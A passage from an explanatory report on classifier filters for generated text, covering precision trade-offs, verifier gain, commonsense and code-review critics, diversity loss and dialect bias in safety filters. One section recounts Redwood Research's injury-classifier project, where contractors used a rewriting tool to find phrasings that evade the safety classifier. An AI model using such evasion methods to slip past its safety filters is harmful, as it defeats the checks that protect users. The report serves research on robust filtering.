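| 2 | 30.0% | **42.9%** | 40.6% | 32.1% | 17.1% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 55.7% | **65.3%** | 58.8% | 36.6% |
| 10 | 30.0% | 57.5% | 75.5% | **76.3%** | 57.7% |
| 20 | 30.0% | 57.6% | 77.4% | **83.1%** | 76.9% |
| 50 | 30.0% | 57.6% | 77.4% | 83.7% | **86.2%** |

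Iyengar found the same pattern in the SWE-Bench Verified patches. With one attempt per issue, a threshold of 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar proposes a planning method that uses a small labelled sample to set the threshold. This method used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time, and using average rates for a mixed set of prompts can give badly wrong results. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate on the problems in Iyengar's sample of the MATH benchmark is 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would produce at least one correct answer for 96% of them. The real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

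Mixed difficulty also lowers the highest success rate the system can reach. Suppose that 60% of outputs are good for half of the prompts and none are good for the other half, with T = 0.8 and F = 0.1 for both groups. The overall base rate is still 30%. Given enough attempts, the system succeeds on 92% of the easier prompts and none of the others, or 46% overall, compared with the 77% calculated from the pooled rates. After twenty attempts, the filter has also accepted a bad output for 88% of the prompts with no good outputs.

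If a system picks at random among accepted outputs, further attempts after the first acceptance don't improve its chance of success. Iyengar simulated a system that stops at the first acceptance, using programming-contest problems with the public unit tests as the filter. It matched the success rate of a system that used its whole allowance, while using 5 to 25% less. Using the savings on unsolved problems raised the success rate by about half a percentage point. The gain was small partly because no generator solved most of the problems.

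### When a wrong acceptance does harm

Iyengar's formula treats a bad output and no output as equally unsuccessful. In practice a bad output is often worse. A program with a hidden bug can do damage that returning no program would not.

Suppose a good output is worth 1, a bad one is worth −c, and returning nothing is worth 0. Accepted outputs then have a positive average value only if precision is above c/(1 + c). For c = 4, precision must be above 80%. For c = 8, it must be above about 89%, which the invented classifier can't reach at any threshold, so the best policy with it is to always return nothing.

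If we ignore the computation used, the best number of attempts for a single prompt is either zero or as many as possible. The chance of accepting a good output is the same on every attempt, and so is the chance of accepting a bad one, so if one attempt is worth making, so is the next. This need not hold for a mixed set of prompts, because the filter accepts good outputs for the easy prompts early, and the prompts that remain are increasingly those for which an accepted output is likely to be bad.

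Stroebl and colleagues measured this in 2024 with unit tests as the filter. They used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks, and accepted a program if it passed the benchmark's original tests. They used a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to determine whether the program was correct. For each model, they generated 200 programs per task and replayed them in 1,000 random orders. They calculated the average reward for up to 200 attempts, with a penalty for accepting a wrong program of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the value of a correct one.

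The best number of attempts was often below ten, even with no penalty for computation. When the penalty for accepting a wrong program was four times the value of a correct one, the best number was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. When the penalty was high enough, the best number was zero.

Their simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B treats 58% of the tasks as easy, with 87% of programs correct, and the rest as hard, with 13% correct. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These rates imply that 84% of the programs accepted on the first attempt are correct. After one rejection, the task has an 83% chance of being hard, so only 58% of the programs accepted on the second attempt are correct, and 42% of those accepted on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worth making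 but the third is not. If it does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one attempt, and if it does ten times as much, the system should make none.

The numbers depend heavily on the generator. For Code Llama and Cohere's Command models, wrong acceptances grew much more slowly as attempts increased, so the best number of attempts was far higher when mistakes did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. The models are old, and a classifier makes different mistakes from a test suite, so "fewer than ten" is not a rule for other filters. The mechanism applies to any filter that accepts some bad outputs, provided the prompts differ in difficulty.

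The ceiling on precision also limits how much a weak generator can gain from more computation. If a stronger model's first attempts are correct more often than a weaker model's accepted outputs, the weaker model cannot match it by making more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found many such cases when they compared weaker models with GPT-4o. The weaker models' accepted programs were also more likely to be wrong, so F measured on one generator may not hold for another.

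### Verifier gain

A precision of 90% is impressive if the generator was right 30% of the time and nearly worthless if it was right 89% of the time. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure that accounts for this, which they call verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision − π.

The gain from filtering is π(1 − π)(T − F) divided by the acceptance rate, where π is the base rate of good outputs and T and F are the rates at which the filter accepts good and bad outputs. The gain is zero when T and F are equal and negative when F is higher. It is largest when the generator is often wrong but sometimes right. For T = 0.8 and F = 0.1, the gain is 25 percentage points at a base rate of 5%, 47 points at 30% and 9 points at 90%.

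Lu and colleagues studied 37 models on nine sets of problems, using prompted judges that answered "correct" or "incorrect". To test verifier gain as a measure, they took 12 models and tried every pairing of generator and judge, resampling up to ten times and keeping the last answer if the judge accepted none. Pairs with higher verifier gain tended to improve more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

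The judge's accuracy predicted improvement poorly by comparison. Models that were better at solving problems were also more accurate judges, but they did not improve their own answers more than weaker models did. They were more likely to accept wrong answers when the answers were their own or came from a related model. Gains were smallest when a model judged its own answers and largest when the judge came from a different family. Across families, the judge accepted more wrong answers the more its own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging.

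One possible reason for the small gains from self-judging is that newer reasoning models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Gains were also larger on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual recall questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it.

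Verifier gain has two weaknesses as a planning tool. First, it ignores the number of draws required. The last two rows of the first table have the same gain of 56.5 points, but one needs ten times as many draws as the other. Second, it can mislead when developers calculate it over a whole dataset, as Lu and colleagues do. In the earlier example where half of the prompts have no good outputs, one round of filtering gives a pooled precision of 77% and a gain of 47 points. But resampling each prompt until the filter accepts something raises the share of good outputs by only 16 points, to 46%. As with AUC, developers of a system that must answer every prompt need to calculate the gain for each prompt separately.

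## What have trained filters achieved in experiments?

In two experiments, from 2021 and 2022 respectively, people checked the filtered outputs, and the published figures are enough to work out T and F. West and colleagues' filter cut the share of unacceptable statements in a machine-written collection from 21.5% to 3.6%, but removed more than half of the good statements. Ziegler and colleagues' filter cut the share of story sentences that injured a character from 2.4% to about 0.003%, and removed about a quarter of the harmless ones. The later filters described below performed more like West's than Ziegler's.

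### Filtering commonsense statements

West and colleagues wanted to expand ATOMIC, a hand-written collection of if-then statements about everyday events. Each statement joins an event to an inference, as in "X starts running, so X gets in shape". GPT-3 wrote 165,000 events, and a smaller version of GPT-3 wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations, such as what X wants afterwards or what might prevent the event. Removing duplicates and fragments left about 6.5 million statements. West and colleagues estimate that these cost $6,000 to generate, compared with about $40,000 for some 600,000 human-written ones.

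Three crowdworkers rated each statement in a sample. They found 78.5% of GPT-3's statements acceptable, compared with 86.8% of the human-written ones. GPT-3 had therefore produced far more acceptable statements than people had, but also more than a million unacceptable ones.

West and colleagues trained their filter, or "critic", on 8,000 of GPT-3's statements, each labelled by one person. The labelling took about as much work as an ordinary human evaluation. The filter was RoBERTa-Large, a language model from 2019 with a few hundred million parameters. They got the best results by first training it on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other.

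The table shows the results at four thresholds. The last two columns are approximate values calculated from the first two, with statements that raters could not judge counted as bad.

| Statements accepted | Precision | T | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no filter) | 78.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 88% | 42% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 79% | 27% |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 56% | 10% |
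| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 47% | 6% |

The most lenient filter removed 1.4 million statements, more than half of them bad. Tightening the filter to keep 2.5 million statements instead of 3.0 million raised precision by only 1.1 percentage points, and roughly nine in ten of the additional statements it removed were good. The sampling error at the strictest threshold is about one point either way, so even that gain is uncertain.

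The examples lost to filtering hardly mattered for this purpose, because the most strictly filtered version was still four times the size of the human-written collection and nearly ten percentage points more accurate.

West and colleagues also tested what the critic had learned. Some bad statements contain an event or inference that makes little sense by itself, such as "PersonX has a fire in the bath". In others, each half is fine but the two don't fit together, as when X can't find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt. They compared the full critic with versions that had less information:

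| Critic | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 79.3 |
| Inference only | 81.9 |
| Event only | 86.2 |
| Event and inference, scored separately and combined | 87.1 |
| Full critic | 94.0 |

A critic could achieve slightly more than half of the improvement over random scores without checking whether the inference followed from the event. The rest required comparing the two, so the full critic did more than detect awkward wording, though awkward wording accounted for much of its success.

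West and colleagues checked whether filtering had left only safe, repetitive statements by removing those that shared too much wording with others for the same event and relation. This left 68% of the unfiltered statements and 80% of those that passed the strictest filter. They suggest the share rose because GPT-3 tends to use stock sentence structures when its statements are inconsistent. Part of the rise may also come from the smaller number of statements after filtering, since each one has fewer others to resemble. The number of mutually dissimilar statements still fell from 4.4 million to 2.0 million.

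### Training models on the filtered statements

The statements were meant as training data, so the more important test was whether filtering them produced a better model. West and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL, which is about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, on three versions of the collection. Each model then wrote inferences for 1,000 event-relation pairs from the human-written test set, and people rated the inferences.

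| Training data | Acceptable statements in the data | Acceptable inferences from the model |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million, unfiltered | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| 4.4 million, filtered | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| 2.5 million, filtered | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| 0.6 million, human-written | 86.8% | 81.5% |

GPT-3 scored 73.3% on this test. The smaller model beat it even without a filter, and West and colleagues could not fully explain why. One reason they suggest is that the smaller model had to learn only one kind of task.

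Filtering the data from 4.4 to 2.5 million statements removed about 1.6 million good statements and 0.3 million bad ones, but the model still improved by 4.6 points. At this scale, removing errors helped more than losing good statements hurt. However, raising the data's accuracy from 78.5% to 96.4% increased the model's share of acceptable inferences by only nine points, about half as much as the data improved.

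Training on filtered statements also ensures that the model gives an answer for every event. When the critic filters GPT-3's output directly, it might reject every inference for some event, so West and colleagues left GPT-3 with the critic out of the comparison.

More recent work suggests that filtering training data helps less when the generator is better. *CuratorKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit with two automatic quality gates for synthetic data. It reports tests in which a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on outputs from three generators, with and without the gates, and scored on how closely its answers overlapped with reference answers. With the smallest generator (1.7 billion parameters), filtering raised the score by 3.1%, from 0.523 to 0.539. With generators of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gain was 0.5%. Replacing the smallest generator with the largest, without any filter,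 raised the score from 0.523 to 0.573, an increase more than three times the largest gain from filtering.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wanted to know whether a classifier could become reliable enough to prevent every failure in systems where a single failure could be catastrophic. They chose physical injury in fiction as a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe.

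The generator was a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, fine-tuned on fan fiction. Given three sentences from a story, it wrote the next one. A sentence was bad if, on its most natural reading, it introduced a new injury or revealed that an existing one was worse than the reader would expect. Injuries included illness, death and anything at least as serious as a bruise or a cut.

The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, with 304 million parameters. Its training set contained 166,210 labelled examples, about twenty times as many as West and colleagues used. Injuries are uncommon even in fan fiction, so the team collected passages that were likely to lead to one, and repeated the examples with injuries up to five times in training. They also counted every "Unsure" label as an injury, to make the classifier cautious.

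The classifier estimated the probability of injury, and the filter accepted a sentence only if this estimate was below about 0.2%. Because the training data contained so many extra examples of injury, 0.2% is not a literal estimate of the risk.

The team chose the threshold by measuring story quality. Contractors compared pairs of unfiltered sentences that continued the same prompt and picked the better one. With these ratings, the team could simulate filtering at any threshold and estimate how often people would prefer the filtered sentence to an unfiltered one, where 50% would mean that filtering made no difference. They chose the strictest threshold at which the lower end of the 95% confidence interval stayed above 48%.

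A separate test with 5,000 prompts confirmed the choice. The first classifier's filtered sentences won 49.3% of comparisons, with ties counted as half. The team recorded a tie without asking anyone whenever the filter would have accepted both sentences. This is fair because both sentences then come from the same distribution, but it decided nearly three quarters of the comparisons in advance. Each remaining comparison paired a sentence the filter would have rejected with its replacement. The overall result implies that the replacement won between 47% and 48% of these, with a margin of error of two or three points, so the rejected sentences were at most slightly better than their replacements.

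### From 2.4% to 0.003%

To test the filter, contractors labelled 100,033 new sentences that the team had not selected for injuries. Two people labelled each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. They marked 2,447 sentences, or 2.4%, as injurious. The first classifier's filter accepted two of these and rejected 25.5% of the harmless sentences.

The paper reports these errors as false negatives and false positives because injury is its positive class. In this report's terms, F is 0.08% and T is 74.5%.

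By these counts, two of roughly 72,700 accepted sentences were injurious, or 0.0028%. The system's failure rate differs slightly from this figure because the system resamples until it has a sentence for every prompt.

Suppose the filter accepts 90% of sentences that continue a peaceful scene, all of them harmless. It accepts 10% of sentences that continue a battle scene, and a tenth of those accepted are injurious. If there are equally many prompts of each kind and the system draws one sentence per prompt, battle scenes supply 10% of the accepted sentences, so 1% of the accepted sentences are injurious. If the system instead resamples until it has an accepted sentence for every prompt, half of its outputs continue battle scenes, so 5% are injurious.

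Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted test sentence a weight:

failure rate = Σ wᵢcᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ.

Here cᵢ is 1 if sentence i is injurious and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is 1 divided by the filter's acceptance rate for that sentence's prompt. Prompts with low acceptance rates supply fewer accepted sentences to the test, and the larger weights compensate for the shortfall. In the example, both kinds of scene end up with the same total weight, and the formula gives 5%. The team estimated each prompt's acceptance rate by generating 100 more sentences for that prompt.

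The correction made little difference for the first classifier, whose estimated failure rate was 0.0030%. The prompts varied greatly in difficulty, however. The filters rejected 25 to 30% of randomly drawn sentences but 50 to 60% of those drawn during resampling, because difficult prompts needed more draws. The system therefore drew 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it accepted, rather than the about 1.4 expected from the pooled acceptance rate.

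An estimate based on two failures is very uncertain. The published 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.007%. If failures follow the usual statistics for rare events, two observed failures are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.01%, even without the weights. The weights add to the uncertainty because they range from 1 to 100. They sum to roughly 100,000, the number of test sentences, so one failure on a prompt with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate to about 0.1%. Ziegler and colleagues warn that they probably missed a few failures of this kind. The NeurIPS version of the paper gives the counts of accepted injuries, but its main text omits the 0.003% estimate.

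The few failures were also hard to judge. Between them, the team's four classifiers accepted four different injurious sentences, only one of which the researchers considered clearly injurious. In another, a character tells Logan, "You didn't look so good last time I saw you", which could mean that he was hurt or drunk.

### Training against attacks

The 0.003% figure is for the team's baseline classifier. The project mainly aimed to improve on this baseline through adversarial training, in which people search for inputs that fool a classifier and the developers then train it on those inputs.

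Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 5%. GPT-3 then paraphrased these into 12,514 more. Finally, contractors produced another 4,904 examples using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. After adding each set, the team removed an equal number of ordinary examples to keep the training set the same size, then trained a new classifier.

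| Training data | Injuries accepted, of 2,447 | Harmless sentences rejected | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples only | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% |
| With hand-written attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% |
| With paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% |
| With tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% |

The differences in the last column are far too small to distinguish the classifiers. Adversarial training had no visible effect on performance on ordinary text.

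Ziegler and colleagues report that deliberate attacks took longer against the last classifier than against the first. Contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to fool the last classifier, up from 13 for the first. Without the tool, they needed 44 minutes, up from 20. The successful attacks on the last classifier also seemed milder to one researcher, who rated ten examples for each classifier without knowing which one they had fooled.

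The paper's first author gave a more critical assessment in a LessWrong post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022), writing that the team "fell well short" of its aim of building a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. Random sampling still found failures, and adversarial training had not made them rarer or eliminated the worst ones. After the paper came out, a colleague used the tool for about 40 minutes and produced a sentence that begins "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly". The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough for the filter to accept it.

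A follow-up check suggests that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary 50% threshold, it labelled more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted examples as harmless, although people had labelled most such examples as injurious. dmz thinks the models were too small to learn much from about 6,000 tool-assisted examples. Contractors also had a reason to write borderline cases, which fooled the classifier most easily, so it was trained on few blatant injuries. The team updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Some of the apparent gain in robustness may have come from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the attacks.

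In the comments, one reader reported that GPT-3 also misjudged the exploding-eyes example when asked directly, but got it right when told to go through the text step by step. A member of the team replied that this was unsurprising, because the attack had targeted a different model. The important measure is how hard it is to find a failure by attacking the model being tested, which nobody had tried with step-by-step reasoning.

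The team thought better choices might have led to better results, so they did not take the project as proof that adversarial training fails. They regretted the tone of their first announcement, which they thought had given a misleading impression of how much they had accomplished.

### When rejecting good outputs costs little

The fall from 2.4% to 0.003% came more from the strict threshold than from adversarial training. Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that strict filtering may have reduced quality less in their task than it would in most others. A story can continue in many ways, so if the filter rejects a harmless sentence about a sword, the next sample may have the characters talk instead, and readers will like it about as much.

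In other tasks, drawing more samples may not make up for wrongly rejected outputs. If a programming problem has only one practical solution and the classifier scores it just below the threshold, the filter will reject that solution however many times the generator produces it. On a set of problems with one practical solution each, a filter with a T of 74.5% would leave about a quarter unsolved. In the story task, by contrast, only 4 of the 5,000 prompts had no accepted sentence after 100 draws with the first classifier.

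The quality test may also have missed some loss of quality, since people judged one sentence at a time. The team thought a larger loss might appear in longer stories, but they did not use the filter to write any. For example, if the filter mostly rejects sentences that come close to violence, an adventure story could gradually lose its danger without any single sentence seeming worse.

A forgiving task also makes classifiers harder to compare. With such a strict threshold, each of the four accepted two or three injuries, so the test could not show which was best. A task that penalised both kinds of error would have forced the team to use a more lenient threshold, at which failures are common enough to count. The team's ROC curves did include more lenient thresholds, but they showed no meaningful difference between the classifiers on ordinary text.

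### Later filters

In *Localized Symbolic Knowledge Distillation for Visual Commonsense Models*, Park, Hessel and colleagues (2023) applied the method of West and colleagues to images. ChatGPT wrote a question, an answer and a reason based on written descriptions of a picture and its parts. Mistakes in the descriptions often led it to write about things that were not in the picture. The team trained a critic, which took the image as input, on 20,000 labelled examples. Only 45% of the unfiltered examples were good. When the filter rejected the lowest-scoring 80%, about 70% of the remaining examples were good.

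In *CANDLE*, Wang, Fang and colleagues (2024) expanded ATOMIC in two steps. ChatGPT replaced part of an event with a broader idea, such as "exercising in the gym" with "healthy lifestyle". Llama 2 then replaced that idea with a new example, such as going on a balanced diet. For each step, the team filtered about 6.2 million outputs with a classifier from an earlier project, and experts rated a sample.

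| Threshold | Broader ideas accepted | Precision | New examples accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6.2 million | 82.6% | 6.2 million | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 million | 88.1% | 4.2 million | 84.4% |
| 0.7 | 3.3 million | 93.5% | 3.1 million | 89.1% |
| 0.9 | 2.1 million | 97.2% | 2.2 million | 94.5% |

Many of these outputs were repeats. At the strictest threshold, the share of distinct entries fell from 13.8% to 10.3% for the broader ideas but rose from 10.9% to 17.3% for the new examples, so filtering can reduce or increase variety.

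A more recent filter checks machine-written comments on code. In *BitsAI-CR*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a system at ByteDance in which one fine-tuned language model looks for problems in new code and another decides whether each comment is correct. They favour precision because developers who receive too many wrong comments start to ignore all of them. On a test set of 400 comments, the filter accepted 45%, with a precision of 77.1% and a T of 69%, which implies that half of the 400 comments were good.

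The next table compares the filters, using the strictest threshold where more than one was published. T, F and their ratio are mostly calculated from the published figures and are approximate.

| Filter | Base rate | Acceptance rate | Precision | T | F | T/F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West and colleagues, commonsense | 78.5% | 38% | 96.4% | 47% | 6% | 7 |
| Park and colleagues, images | 45% | 20% | 70% | 31% | 11% | 3 |
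| Wang and colleagues, broader ideas | 82.6% | 35% | 97.2% | 41% | 6% | 7 |
| Wang and colleagues, new examples | 77.9% | 36% | 94.5% | 43% | 9% | 5 |
| Sun and colleagues, code comments | 50% | 45% | 77.1% | 69% | 20% | 3 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, injuries | 97.6% | 73% | 99.997% | 74.5% | 0.08% | 900 |

T/F is the factor by which a filter multiplies the odds that an output is good. For five of the six filters, T/F is between 3 and 7, so much of the difference in their precision comes from the generators. With a T/F of 7, a generator that was right half the time would reach a precision of only about 88%.

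The injury filter did much better than the others, even allowing for the uncertainty of a figure based on two sentences. It had far more training data than the first two critics in the table, and most injuries are probably easier to recognise than a faulty inference or a mistaken comment on code. The experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each factor contributed.

### The code-comment filter in more detail

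Sun and colleagues compared three ways of training their filter. The first version answered only yes or no, and accepted 77.5% of the good comments and 45% of the bad ones. The second wrote out its reasoning before answering, which raised precision only slightly, from 63.3% to 65.8%, and took 31 seconds per comment instead of 1.7. ByteDance chose the third, which learned to give its answer first and then explain it. This version was as fast as the first, because the system needs only the answer when in use, and it accepted 69% of the good comments but only about 20% of the bad ones.

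The filter looked weaker in a test of the whole system on 1,397 code samples. It raised precision from 57.0% to 65.6% but lowered the share of known problems that the system found from 45.5% to 39.8%. It therefore accepted about 87% of the good comments and 61% of the bad ones. A prompted language model judged which comments were correct. ByteDance had fine-tuned the same model to make both the generator and the filter, so the judge may have made some of the same mistakes as they did.

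The filter barely improved the precision of comments from other generators, raising it from 10.1% to 10.6% for Qwen2.5-Coder and from 9.3% to 9.5% for DeepSeek-V2.5. The filter's training data came mainly from ByteDance's own system, so it may have learned to catch only that system's typical mistakes. The test may also partly explain the result, because it counted a comment as correct only if it matched the problem on record for that code. A filter that checks for factual errors should accept a true comment about something else, but the test would count that comment as incorrect.

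During use at ByteDance, people checked a sample of comments every day. Precision after filtering rose from 35.6% to a peak of 75% during the project. Most of this gain came from improvements to the generator, whose unfiltered precision rose from 27.9% to 62.6%. The filter added about 8 percentage points at the start and 12 at the end.

The software company Atlassian trained a filter for code review comments on more than 50,000 machine-written examples, each labelled by whether it had led a developer to change the code. This needs no extra work from human labellers, but it measures usefulness only indirectly, since developers can ignore a good comment or change the code for some other reason. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that over a year's use of the whole system in more than 1,900 code repositories, the median time to complete a code change fell by 30.8% and people wrote 35.6%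 fewer comments. The filter is only one part of that system, so these figures don't show how much it contributed.

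## Does filtering make the outputs less diverse?

A perfect filter preserves the balance among a generator's good outputs. A trained classifier usually shifts that balance because it accepts some kinds of good output at higher rates than others. Measured diversity can still rise after filtering if the bad outputs repeated one another more than the good ones did.

### Measuring diversity

"Diversity" can mean the number of distinct outputs, the share of outputs that are distinct, or the range of kinds the outputs cover. A filter can change one of these a lot while barely changing the others.

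To count distinct outputs, developers often convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat two texts as duplicates if their embeddings are similar enough. Lingo and Chhajer (2026), in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, set the limit at a cosine similarity of 0.85. They had GPT-5-mini write 1,000 ideas for sustainable packaging and estimate, for each idea, the chance that another language model would suggest it. They then worked out what would happen if a filter rejected every idea rated at 10% or more. (This filter relies on the model's assessment of its own ideas, not on a trained classifier.)

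Of the 1,000 ideas, 970 were unlike any earlier idea. The filter would accept 148 ideas, of which 144 were distinct in this sense. The share of distinct ideas is 97% with or without the filter, but their number falls by 85%. Lingo and Chhajer count this as a success because the rejected ideas were predictable, though a developer who needed a large and varied dataset would probably disagree.

Two measures similar to the share of distinct outputs are the average distance between two outputs' embeddings and the Gini–Simpson index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs belong to different kinds.

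Measuring coverage requires a list of the kinds of output that should appear. In *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026) grouped people's comments on each YouTube video by meaning, then calculated what share of these groups machine-written comments covered, giving larger groups more weight. On recent news videos, comments from a mixture of language models had an average pairwise distance of 0.58 and covered 77% of the human groups. When each model had a particular aspect of the video to discuss, the distance rose only to 0.62, but coverage rose to 94%.

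Without a reference set, researchers can count the clusters that an algorithm finds in the outputs, but the count is unreliable. Lingo and Chhajer ran the same unfiltered generator three times and found 2, 14 and 17 clusters.

### What a perfect filter changes

Suppose that 90% of a generator's good outputs for a prompt are in a common style and 10% are in a rare one. A perfect filter accepts all of them and nothing else, so the accepted outputs have the same nine-to-one mix. This is true whether the base rate is 80% or 8%. (Over many prompts, even a perfect filter leaves fewer outputs for the prompts that the generator handles badly, as the next section explains.)

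The filter still moves the generator's distribution, by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of −ln A given earlier, where A is the acceptance rate. To see why, write p(y) for the probability of a text before filtering and q(y) for its probability afterwards. The divergence is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) ÷ p(y)),

where the sum runs over all texts that q can produce. The ratio q(y) ÷ p(y) is 1 ÷ A for every accepted text, so the sum comes to ln(1 ÷ A), or −ln A.

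Accepting half of the outputs moves the distribution by 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, and accepting a tenth moves it by 2.30 nats. These figures depend only on the fraction of outputs the filter accepts. Keeping the good half of a generator's outputs moves the distribution as much as keeping the bad half, so a developer can't tell from the divergence whether the filter has removed errors or good variety.

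### How an imperfect filter narrows the range

Now suppose the filter accepts 95% of good outputs in the common style but only 40% of those in the rare style. For 1,000 good outputs, the result is:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Common style | 900 | 855 |
| Rare style | 100 | 40 |
| Share in the rare style | 10% | 4.5% |
| Gini–Simpson index | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Styles present | 2 | 2 |

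The overall true acceptance rate looks high at 89.5%, and precision doesn't measure the loss because every output in the table is good. A developer would notice the loss only by calculating T for each style. Counting the styles wouldn't show it, since both still appear after filtering. If the rare outputs were instead 100 different styles with one output each, about 60 of those styles would disappear.

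Filtering multiplies the ratio of rare to common outputs by 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or 0.42. Training a new generator on the accepted outputs and filtering again would compound this loss of diversity (discussed in a later section).

The weather assistant's filter had a much larger gap, with true acceptance rates above 95% for two generators and below 10% for another.

### When measured diversity rises

Suppose 540 of 600 good outputs are distinct, but only 160 of 400 bad outputs are. Before filtering, 70% of all outputs are distinct. A perfect filter raises this to 90% because the bad outputs were more repetitive. The number of distinct outputs falls from 700 to 540, but all 160 lost ones were bad. West and colleagues' commonsense filter also raised the share of dissimilar statements while reducing their number.

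In other cases the bad outputs are the unusual ones. Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, had GPT-3 write training examples for eight text-classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. Some texts were out of scope: they fell outside the task or fitted none of its labels. One of the researchers checked 360 texts per task and found enough out-of-scope examples to train filters for four tasks. The filters were linear classifiers that used embeddings as input.

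Filtering either left diversity unchanged or reduced it, as measured by the average distance between embeddings. The filters removed very little when GPT-3 ran at a low temperature, which makes it favour its most likely words. When the researchers pushed GPT-3 towards less likely words, the filters removed more and diversity fell slightly, though some of the changes were within the margin of error.

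A fall in this measure does not necessarily mean that good variety was lost, because out-of-scope texts tend to be far from the others, and removing them lowers the average distance. The filters were also hard to assess. On the film reviews, the classifier was 97.2% accurate, but accepting everything would have been about 96.4% accurate. Filtering had no consistent effect on the accuracy of models trained on the data.

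Measured diversity also depends on the size of the set. Tripto and colleagues found that it fell as they included more comments per video, whether people or language models had written the comments. A small filtered set can therefore look more diverse than the large set it came from. Comparing random samples of equal size from the two sets avoids this problem.

### Registers and dialects

Developers often use classifiers to select web text for training language models, and similar classifiers can filter synthetic data. Tripto and colleagues tested how such tools treat online discussion. They joined short comments into documents, then applied standard filters that remove duplicates, garbled text, and documents that are unusually predictable or unpredictable to a small language model. The filters kept the largest shares of the human comments and the most varied machine-written ones.

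Tripto and colleagues also scored the documents with two trained classifiers, one for general quality and one for educational value, but did not use the scores to reject any. Comments from every source scored low for educational value. They conclude that standard filters favour structured, knowledge-rich text and under-represent social discussion. A developer who filtered by the educational score would keep few comments, however varied they were. That is reasonable for building a textbook corpus but not for training a model to understand casual conversation.

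Dialects raise a more serious problem, because a filter meant to judge what a text means may reject it for how it is written. By 2021, Xu and colleagues had reported that moderation systems penalised minority dialects because of superficial features of the wording. Dodge and colleagues had also found that the list of banned words used to clean C4, a large collection of web text, disproportionately removed text in African American Language.

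Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) report in *Data Caricatures* that C4's banned-word list removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those that an automatic classifier had labelled as African American Language. Sentences that omit "is" or "are", as in "he running", were the most common dialect feature before filtering but far less common afterwards. As intended, the list also removed many texts that dialect speakers considered inappropriate for a language model to produce.

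Deas and colleagues also tested 16 automated filters for language, toxicity and quality on human-written web text. Thirteen gave lower average scores to text labelled as African American Language than to text labelled as White Mainstream English. Doubts about the dialect labels weaken this evidence. Dialect speakers checked documents from C4 that the automatic classifier had labelled as African American Language with at least 90% confidence, and found features of the dialect in only 23%. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. If the test documents had the same problem, some of the low scores reflected poor text rather than dialect.

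Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, avoided this problem by comparing different versions of the same text. They used GPT-5.4 to rewrite prompts for image generators in five dialects of English, then passed them to existing safety filters. One of these was a small trained classifier that screens for unsafe content. These are its results on 2,400 harmless prompts:

| Version of the prompt | Harmless prompts rejected | T |
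|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 84.4% |
| African American Vernacular English | 32.4% | 67.6% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Colloquial Singaporean English | 21.3% | 78.7% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 84.3% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 92.0% |

If a tenth of the harmless prompts were in Chicano English and the rest in standard English, filtering would reduce the Chicano English share from 10% to 6.9%.

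Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the gaps. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until their embeddings had moved as far as those of the dialect versions, but this changed the rejection rate by less than half a percentage point. The direction of the bias varies between filters. OpenAI's moderation service rejected almost no harmless prompts in any dialect, but it caught fewer of the harmful ones in four of the five dialects.

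The dialect prompts are machine translations, and no native speakers checked them. They may exaggerate features that real speakers use sparingly, so the results are better evidence that the bias exists than of how large it is in practice.

### Training towards the filtered distribution

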